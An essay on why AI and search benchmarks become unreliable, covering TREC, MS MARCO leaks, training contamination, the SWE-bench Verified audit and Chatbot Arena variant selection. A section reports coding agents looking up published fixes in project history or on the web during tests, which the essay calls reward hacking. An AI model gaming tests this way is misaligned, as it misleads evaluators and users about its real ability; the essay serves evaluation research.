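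The topics are usually new too. NIST's assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, both write topics and judge the documents (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*). A participant could still read the topics during those weeks and adjust the queries by hand. TREC allows this but classes the result as a manual run to distinguish it from the output of an automatic system.

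The assessors don't know which systems returned a document, how many did, or how highly they ranked it. This prevents favouritism, but assessors can still be inconsistent. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, examined pairs of nearly identical documents in which the assessor had marked at least one relevant. In 15% to 19% of these pairs, the assessor had marked the other not relevant.

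NIST also has no search engine to promote, and according to its guide, there is no such thing as "winning" TREC. NIST forbids participants to use their TREC results in advertising, which removes much of the commercial reward for cheating.

After each cycle, NIST publishes the topics, judgements and runs. Other researchers can then test new systems without paying for new judgements, but nobody can be sure the systems were built without using the answers. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, call TREC's single submission the gold standard and a published test collection the worst case. Researchers can try any number of variants on a published collection, nobody records the attempts, and the failures tend not to appear in papers.

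Trying many variants raises the reported score even if the researcher never looks at an answer. Suppose an agent's score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical figure in the SWE-bench Verified experiment with 60,000 attempts. The best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the agent's average by luck.

### Plugging leaks on the MS MARCO leaderboards

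Neural search models could be out of date in six months, so a yearly test was too slow for researchers working on them. In 2018 the organisers of MS MARCO, a set of real questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine, opened a leaderboard for systems that search its 8.8 million passages. They added one for whole documents in 2020. Anyone could download the test queries, but the organisers kept the judgements secret. They usually scored each submission within a couple of days.

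In *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) compare TREC to a game in which all the players move at once, and a leaderboard to one in which they take turns. Each new score on a leaderboard gives every group a little information about the secret judgements. A group might submit several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values and report the best. Several groups might unintentionally do much the same thing by submitting slightly changed versions of the leader's published code. Some of the changes will raise the score by chance, and the next group will build on those. Sharing code, normally good scientific practice, makes this leak worse.

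Lin and colleagues also worried that somebody would combine the top entries and take first place. This had happened at the end of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, where teams blended hundreds of models into a winner that Netflix decided wasn't worth the effort of deploying. Other participants hid their identity by submitting under a vague name, sometimes from a throwaway account, and asked the organisers to add their real name if the score was good.

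The organisers gradually introduced rules against all this. A group could submit at most two runs in any 30 days, and couldn't submit runs that differed only in minor settings. It had to identify itself, although the organisers would hide its name for up to nine months while a paper went through anonymous review. Participants also encrypted their runs so that rivals couldn't search them for clues. But encryption also prevents outsiders from rescoring the runs, and much of the evidence that TREC's rankings are reliable comes from outsiders who rescored the runs in NIST's public archive.

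It's hard to tell how well the rules worked. Craswell and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the test queries and ranked the leading systems again on each. The top system stayed first in 91% of the samples for documents and 73% for passages. This is weak evidence about leakage, although Lin and colleagues take some comfort from it. The samples came from the same queries that participants might have tuned their systems to, so a tuned system would stay on top. Craswell and colleagues recognise this problem and had every document submission also answer 45 queries that didn't count towards the public score. A system that had merely adapted to the public queries should do worse on the hidden ones, although 45 queries can reveal only a fairly large difference.

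### When training queries match the test topics

Limits on submissions can't help if the test topics are already in the training data. MS MARCO and ORCAS, a related log of searches and clicks, together supply more than 10 million training queries. Researchers often train systems on these queries and test them on older TREC collections, such as Robust04. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) searched the training queries for close matches to Robust04's 250 topics. A program picked out queries with similar meanings, and two people checked the closest ones. They confirmed near-duplicates for 172 topics, or 69%.

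To measure the effect, the researchers trained five neural search models on three kinds of data. One kind had no overlap with the test, while another included a fixed number of near-duplicate queries. The last included actual test topics with their judgements, as an upper limit on what leakage could do. They repeated this for two smaller collections from TREC's Common Core track. The best model, monoT5, had these nDCG@10 scores:

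| Test collection | No leakage | Near-duplicate queries | Actual test topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| Common Core 2017 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| Common Core 2018 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |

Near-duplicates didn't help monoT5 on Robust04, possibly because Robust04's documents date from 1989 to 1996, while the MS MARCO pages date from around 2018. Learning which modern web page answers a question about Lyme disease may not help much with finding old news stories about it. The gains were larger on the more recent collections, but none of monoT5's gains from near-duplicates was statistically significant.

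Even small effects from leakage could change a ranking. On Robust04, a model called KNRM scored 0.194 without leakage, just behind another called Duet at 0.201. With near-duplicates of test queries in its training data, KNRM scored 0.214, ahead of Duet's score without leakage. A comparison between two systems may therefore be unfair if only one trained on the overlapping queries.

Fröbe and colleagues found their results reassuring overall, because the effects were mostly small and shrank as the leaked queries became a smaller share of the training data. The results are less reassuring for AI evaluation. A near-duplicate query in the training data is paired with a relevant page from a different collection, so the search system still has to rank documents it hasn't seen. But when a mathematics problem leaks, the answer often leaks with it, and a leaked coding task may include the exact fix.

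### How answers reach an AI model

The most obvious way for answers to reach a system is through training on the test itself. Developers gather training text from the web, where public benchmarks appear along with their answers. A developer can search the training data for exact copies and delete them, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions of the questions may remain. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered or partly hidden test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

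A model can also learn test answers from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model memorised a benchmark, its outputs may include reworded solutions, which the new model can learn even if its developer never handled the benchmark. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that even benchmarks with restricted access may leak this way.

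All of these are forms of contamination, because the system gets the answers through training. An AI agent with tools may instead find the answer during the test by searching the web or the files supplied with the task, which cleaning the training data does not prevent.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty marking can combine. It tests whether a model can fix bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks.

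Some of the successes looked suspicious too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month rise in the best score.

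OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised answers. For each task, it gave another model, GPT-5, the task's ID, description, tests and reference fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the model under test to reproduce what it had memorised, and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the reference fix and might have revealed it, a second judge checked the strongest cases of apparent memorisation for such leaks.

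All three models could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This is convincing evidence that the tasks had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models remembered, so we can't tell from this probe how many points the leak added to their scores.

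For the other half of the audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the code | 35.5% |
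| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and the rate among the other 362 was probably lower. Even if all 362 were sound, the 82 or so defective tasks would make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of these could be passed without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%, compared with the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

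Unlike random faults, the defects also favoured models that had memorised leaked answers. A capable model that had not memorised the project might write working code and fail because the tests required a name that the task didn't specify, while a weaker model that had memorised the original fix would pass. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to pass the underspecified tests.

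OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop too. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination in OpenAI's probe, though leakage was a concern there too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score on the model's launch page in April because of evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

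### Looking up the answer during the test

Agents could also find answers in SWE-Bench Pro without remembering them. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) describes an analysis by Datacurve, the maker of the DeepSWE benchmark. The files supplied with each task contained the project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. Most models did not use it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed.

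In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, published a larger study of the problem, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the agent had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost exactly, and in 9% it had searched the project's history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

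Cursor then reran the benchmark with both routes closed. It removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for approved sites where the agent could install software. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that another model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.48 points lower in a separate test that guarded against looking up answers.

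The share of answers an agent looks up is a poor measure of how much its score is inflated. If Opus 4.8 looked up 63% of its successful answers, they account for about 55 of its 87 points. Its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without doing so, either by programming or from memory. It may have looked up the fix because that was easier. This could also explain why Opus 4.6 lost so little in Cursor's test although Datacurve had found it copying, but the two companies used different set-ups.

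Cursor's results for another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show what look-up can do to a ranking:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Access closed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 was ahead of Opus 4.6 by almost three points with open access and behind by more than four without it. Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting under both conditions, and Composer dropped from ninth place to last without open access. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.61, well below the roughly 0.9 that IR researchers found when they changed the assessors. Some of the swaps are probably due to chance, since many scores were close. But models differ in how readily they look up answers, so this kind of leak doesn't affect them all equally.

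The lower scores are imperfect measures of ability too. Blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation, which programmers do routinely. The instructions matter too. Jain found that agents tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the lost points must also come from broken tasks that nobody could reliably pass without seeing the original fix.

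Evaluators also have to find every route to the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set-up that hides the project's history and blocks five addresses belonging to GitHub, the site that hosts the code, but warns that these measures may be incomplete. One of the agents in Cursor's study found a fix and the hidden tests on a copy of the benchmark hosted elsewhere. Allowing access only to a short list of approved sites, as Cursor did, is safer than trying to list every site that should be blocked.

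Blocking web access would spoil some tests. A criminal's hacking agent can search for published attacks, so a test without web access could make a dangerous model look safe. In such cases it makes more sense to allow web access and set problems whose solutions aren't online.

### Detecting leaks and rewriting questions

Researchers have several ways to detect contamination. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes one that prompts a model to reproduce test questions, much as OpenAI did. Another checks whether the model assigns the questions a higher probability in their original order than in a shuffled one. A model that trained on the benchmark file may do so, but one that never saw the file should show no such difference. This test fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training. A positive result is generally good evidence of a leak, but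 a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the model may have learned from near-copies or nobody may have found the right prompt.

Researchers who find a leak still don't know what the model would have scored without it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) proposes changing how a contaminated model produces its answers so that it performs like one that never saw the test. Researchers can check such a method on a small model they contaminated themselves, because they have a clean copy to compare it with, but no clean copy exists for a frontier model.

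Rewriting the questions seems like an easy solution, since a model that memorised the wording might not recognise a new version. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, tested 20 ways to rewrite them, including synonyms, translation, extra answer options and entirely new questions based on the old ones. They started with ten models that showed no sign of contamination on any of five benchmarks, then trained them on the test questions.

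The researchers compared the results question by question, because average scores can mislead. Suppose a clean model answers only questions 1 and 2 of 5 correctly. After contamination and rewriting, it answers only questions 4 and 5 correctly. Its score is 40% both times, which makes the rewriting look successful, although four of the five results have changed. Sun and colleagues therefore used two measures:

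fidelity = 1 − share of questions on which the clean model's result changes when the question is rewritten

resistance = 1 − share of rewritten questions on which the result changes after the model trains on the originals

Leaving the questions unchanged gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test might give excellent resistance, but the new test wouldn't measure mathematics. None of the 20 methods had significantly better resistance than unchanged questions on all five benchmarks, and none did well on both fidelity and resistance. The models tested had at most 34 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, but there is no obvious reason why paraphrasing would work better on a more capable model.

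### Private, fresh and encoded questions

A private test set keeps the questions off the web, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds it. OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without describing how it had built or checked the tasks. Ganhotra argues that developers should publish an audit trail with every score, including scores on internal benchmarks. The audit trail would cover faults, hidden requirements and checks for leaks.

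A gap between public and private scores can also be hard to interpret. On SWE-Bench Pro, Morph lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on a private set from commercial projects. The ten-point gap might come from leakage, or the private tasks might be harder. A private set is a better check for leakage if the benchmark's developers write all the questions together and then randomly choose which to keep secret.

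Fresh questions come closest to TREC's method. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems with their dates, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. A new problem may still closely resemble an older one, and an agent with web access may find a recently posted solution. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. The SMART group solved that problem for TREC by running its old systems on each year's new collection, and AI evaluators can do the same as long as developers keep their old models available.

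Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model converts a question into large arrays of numbers, which it uses to write its answer. They argue that training requires the text itself, so a benchmark's developers could feed each question to a widely used model and publish only the numbers needed to continue from that point, with the correct answers in plain text. Other models would need those numbers translated mathematically into their own internal format.

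The idea is ingenious, but it's still a proposal. An imperfect translation would lower some models' scores more than others, and the evaluator would need access to each model's internals. A model that can answer a question from the stored numbers can presumably also repeat the question, which would put the text back into circulation. It's also unclear how the method would work for agents, whose tasks include codebases and tools as well as a written question.

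### What an AI evaluator could copy from TREC

Much of TREC's procedure would work for AI models. An evaluator could ask each developer to name a fixed version of its model, and only then release newly written tasks. Every model would have the same week, tools and number of attempts, and the evaluator would publish every result. Any human markers could receive the answers in random order without the models' names, although a distinctive writing style might still identify a model. The evaluator could then publish the tasks for others to study and use new ones in the next round.

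Developers release models every few weeks, so a yearly round would leave many of them untested for months. Lin and colleagues considered replacing MS MARCO's secret queries every quarter but lacked the organisation and resources to do it. Sun and colleagues note that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost more than $120,000, so replacing an AI benchmark every quarter at that price would cost at least $480,000 a year. Evaluators could probably find the money more easily than enough experts to write harder questions each time. NIST's ban on advertising would also be difficult to copy, because AI companies use benchmark scores to sell their models and could decline to take part.

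Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so the developer receives every question an evaluator asks, including secret ones. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study the questions, but an outsider can't easily check that it complies. TREC also gives its topics to the groups it tests, but this does little harm because the judgements don't exist yet and the next round will use other topics. AI evaluators who want the same protection should treat a question as public once they have sent it to a developer. Testing new models one at a time would then require new questions for each model. Evaluators also can't publish used questions on some subjects, such as how to make a biological weapon.

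The alternative is to bring the model to the test questions. An evaluator can already run open-weight models on its own computers, with no connection to the developer. For other models, the developer would have to hand over a copy or let a neutral organisation run it in a sealed facility. The MS MARCO organisers built a prototype that let participants submit whole systems instead of results, but researchers showed little interest, and the organisers expected companies to worry about exposing private code and data. They also had not worked out who would supply the hardware, and a frontier AI model needs far more of it than a search system does.

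## Reusing the same test for years

A test can become less reliable with reuse even if nobody leaks the answers. Researchers use it to decide which ideas to keep and which results to publish, so some ideas survive because they scored well on that test by chance. Search researchers have reused a few TREC collections for more than twenty years, and several groups have reviewed the published results to see whether this work made search better.

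### Ten years of gains that didn't add up

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, gathered a decade of published scores on TREC collections. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but scores in 2008 were no better overall than in 1998.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, surveyed 108 papers from two leading conferences. On the collections for ordinary document search, only three papers reported a better result than the best automatic run from the original TREC, even though the original groups had worked without seeing the relevance judgements and everyone afterwards could see them. On the TREC-7 collection, a free search system called Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

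A paper can report a real improvement without advancing the field if it starts from a poor system. Suppose a basic search system has a mean average precision of 0.20. One group adds words from a thesaurus to each query and reaches 0.23. Another adds words from the top-ranked documents and also reaches 0.23. Both publish a 15% gain. But the two methods mostly add the same words, so a system that uses both scores only 0.235. The best system from ten years earlier already scored 0.30. Neither group will notice these problems if it compares its method only with the basic system. A significance test doesn't help, because it only checks whether the new system beats the chosen baseline. Armstrong and colleagues found that the baselines used in papers were often worse than the median system originally submitted to TREC.

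The 108 papers were also hard to compare because they used 83 different test collections, which researchers had made by cutting up or combining 11 original ones.

TREC's own participants don't seem to have improved much either. Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. They used these systems as a fixed baseline to compare runs submitted in different years, and found no overall improvement in either the best or the median runs. The SMART group's comparison of its own frozen systems did show large gains over the first eight TRECs, but both results can hold if most of those gains came early.

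Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, say that search "clearly improved" in the twenty years to 2009 and that the tests failed to show it. They don't measure the improvement, but few people would want to go back to a search engine from 1995. Much of what improved web search, such as using the links between pages, was little help in searching a collection of old news stories. Scores in the survey did rise on a web task from 2003, which gives this view some support.

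Both groups may be right, since methods for ranking plain text could have stalled while search as a whole improved. The flat scores still weakened researchers' claims to rank text better, because those claims relied on the same tests.

### From neural ranking to language models

Ten years later, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked whether researchers had heeded the warning. They found 109 papers that reported average precision on Robust04, the TREC collection from 2004. Only six had beaten the best run from 2004, which scored 0.333, and the highest score, 0.369, was from 2009. A third of the 109 papers used a baseline below the 2004 median. In 60% of the 109, even the best result was lower than the score of RM3, the old technique that adds words to the query, with its default settings. Some of these papers were about speed or theory and weren't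 trying to set records, but most of the 18 papers on neural methods also fell short of RM3.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether neural models could improve a system that was already good. They combined each of five models with a well-tuned version of BM25 and RM3, and only one, DRMM, produced a statistically significant gain. DRMM's inventors had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279. On the stronger baseline, the score rose from 0.303 to 0.315, about half as much. Even without a neural model, this baseline scored higher than DRMM had in its inventors' results.

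This experiment used one software library's versions of the models and trained them only on TREC's judgements, so it is weak evidence about models trained on millions of queries. Scores did eventually rise. *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks* (Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury, 2026) analysed 143 publications with results on Robust04 or on DL20, the passage collection from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track. On DL20, recent systems that include a large language model scored 8.8% higher on nDCG@10 than the best run from 2020. On Robust04, such systems have scored about 20% higher since 2023.

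By then, however, the collections had been online for years, and language models train on much of the web. Staudinger and colleagues adapted a method for detecting contamination and found measurable amounts in both collections. Scores fell when they left out the contaminated topics, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the gains came from better methods or from memorization.

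Leaving out contaminated topics makes a small test smaller. If 20 of 50 topics are contaminated, the standard error on the remaining 30 is about 1.3 times as large as on all 50. A lower score on those 30 doesn't prove that the model had memorised the others, because the contaminated topics may have been easier. One check would be to run an old word-matching system, which can't have memorised anything, on both groups of topics. If its score were also lower on the 30, and by as much, the gap would probably be due to difficulty.

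Researchers keep using Robust04 anyway. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) uses only Robust04 to test a way of using a language model more sparingly, and warns that some of the model's relevance judgements may come from memory. Newer collections have limits too. The best systems on the 2019 Deep Learning collection already score about as well as careful human readers.

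### Picking the best of many attempts

Lin (2018) contrasts search research with natural language processing, where researchers tend to copy earlier results into their own table and add a row for their own. This practice makes a weak baseline hard to hide. It also gives everyone the same score to beat, and a developer can beat it by trying many variants and reporting the one that scored highest by luck.

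Suppose a company has ten variants of a model, each of which would solve 80% of an endless supply of similar questions. It runs all ten on a benchmark of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The company can therefore expect to report about 82.8% for a model whose true score is 80%.

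| Equally good variants tried | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |

The first few attempts help the most. Going from 10 variants to 100 adds less than two points.

Variants of one model usually get the same questions wrong, so the errors in their scores aren't independent. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit all ten, every score rises together, and the company gains nothing by choosing among them. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies the figures in the table by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve them, so the best of ten would score 1.4 points too high.

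The variants may also differ in real ability, in which case choosing the top scorer is sensible. Suppose their true scores and the chance errors each have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The top scorer of ten will then score 3.9 points above the average variant, but only half of that lead will be real. The company has probably picked a good model and overstated how good it is. It could correct the overstatement by testing the winner once on new questions.

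When testing for dangerous abilities, evaluators are often right to report the best of many attempts. They want to know how much the model could do for a skilled user, and an estimate a few points too high errs on the side of caution.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, and one with a ten-point lead wins about 51%. Visitors keep supplying new questions, so nobody can memorise an answer key, but developers can still test several variants of a model and pick the one that scored highest, partly by luck.

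*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many variants privately and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic groups, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately.

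They also tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of trying more variants, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

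Arena, the organisation that runs the site, rejected much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped.

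Arena is right that the 17-point gap between the copies is unremarkable. Their intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference between them. But a developer who picks the best of many variants takes advantage of the same chance variation. With a standard error of 11, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure is lower largely because Arena assumes more votes.

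New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model gained 11 points by chance on its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would reduce that gain to about 5.5 points. But a model gets most of its publicity in the week of its release. Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had collected 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

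Singh and colleagues proposed that the site permanently publish the score of every variant and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The first rule seems more useful, because readers could then take into account how many variants a developer had tried. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but the rules would apply to Cohere too.

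Singh and colleagues also pointed out that developers whose models appear often on the site collect more of its visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard isn't representative of the site because it is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by an AI model. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but new votes can't fix the underlying problem, because if a model has learned to please Arena's visitors, more votes from them will confirm its high score.

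### Why reuse has done less damage than expected

Machine learning researchers published their test sets online and competed on them for years, although the standard advice in statistics textbooks is to keep the test set hidden and use it only once. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

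Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Models that do well on it also tend to do well on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and rankings on ImageNet carry over to many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing machine learning benchmarks offer, which is what IR researchers say about test collections.

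New versions of the original tests gave a similar result. When researchers collected new ImageNet test images by imitating the original procedure, model accuracy fell by about 12 points, although much of the drop seems to have come from how the researchers selected the new images. Each one-point gain on the old images still came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. If years of competition had only fitted models to the old images, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

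Programming contests on the website Kaggle offer another check. Contestants see their rank on one set of data throughout the contest, but a separate set, used only once, decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in over a hundred contests and found little evidence that contestants had substantially fitted their models to the first set.

The size of the tests probably helped. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is 0.2 points, and the best of 100 equally accurate models would score only half a point too high by luck. On a 500-task benchmark for AI agents, the same luck could add 4.5 points, which is often more than the gap between the leading models.

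Hardt also gives reasons to expect language model rankings to be less stable. The ImageNet models all trained on the same images, whereas each language model trains on a different collection of web text, and some have seen far more material resembling the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This would be a fairer comparison of what models can learn, but a customer choosing between two finished products wants to compare them as they are.

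In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change which strong model comes first. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the leaderboard sorts models by their average rank. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models, C and D, then join and finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model's scores have changed.

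Rankings of search systems can also change over time. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* compared unchanged systems as their test collection evolved and found that their order changed.

### When the best models bunch together

A benchmark also becomes less useful when all the leading models get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. To measure this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

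R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance error, and near 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how they estimated chance error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so the formula treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 82% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 77%. Their formula gives a standard error of 12 points and an index of 0.84, which counts as highly saturated. Using all 500 questions gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an index of 0.02.

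Akhtar and colleagues also ran the formula with the full number of questions. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Their evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated is therefore much stronger than their evidence that about half are saturated.

The index also doesn't test whether scores are near a ceiling, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all score about 30% would count as saturated, even though a better model could score well above them next month. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

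Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large difference. Secrecy also wouldn't prevent saturation that comes from real progress. If models become able to solve every problem on a private mathematics test, they will all score close to 100%, and secrecy will still have been useful because it shows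 that they didn't memorise the answers.

### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. Otherwise they will be deciding after some developers have scored well on it and have a stake in the decision. A sensible rule would depend on how people use the scores, since a test that no longer separates the best models may still support an absolute claim about a model's performance.

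| What has happened | Use for ranking the best models | Use for absolute claims |
|---|---|---|
| The top models score near 100% and the answer key is sound | Retire | Keep, as evidence that a model can do these tasks |
| The top models bunch well below 100% and the key is sound | Keep, since a better model may pull ahead | Keep |
| The remaining failures are mostly faulty tasks | Repair or retire | Repair or retire |
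| Scores on secret questions lag behind scores on public ones | Retire the public questions | Retire the public questions |

For the first two rows, an organiser could compare the top five models question by question and act once their differences have stayed within chance error for, say, two rounds of new models. The third row requires an audit, which may come late, as it did for SWE-bench Verified.

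To use the last row, the organiser has to set aside secret questions at the start. Suppose a benchmark has 500 public questions and 500 secret ones, and a new model scores 88% on the public half and 82% on the secret half. An old model that was finished before the benchmark came out can't have been tuned to either half, so the difference between its scores shows how much harder the secret half is. If it scores 61% and 59%, difficulty explains about two points of the new model's six-point gap, leaving four. Chance could still produce a four-point gap with this many questions, so the organiser should look for the same pattern in several new models before retiring anything.

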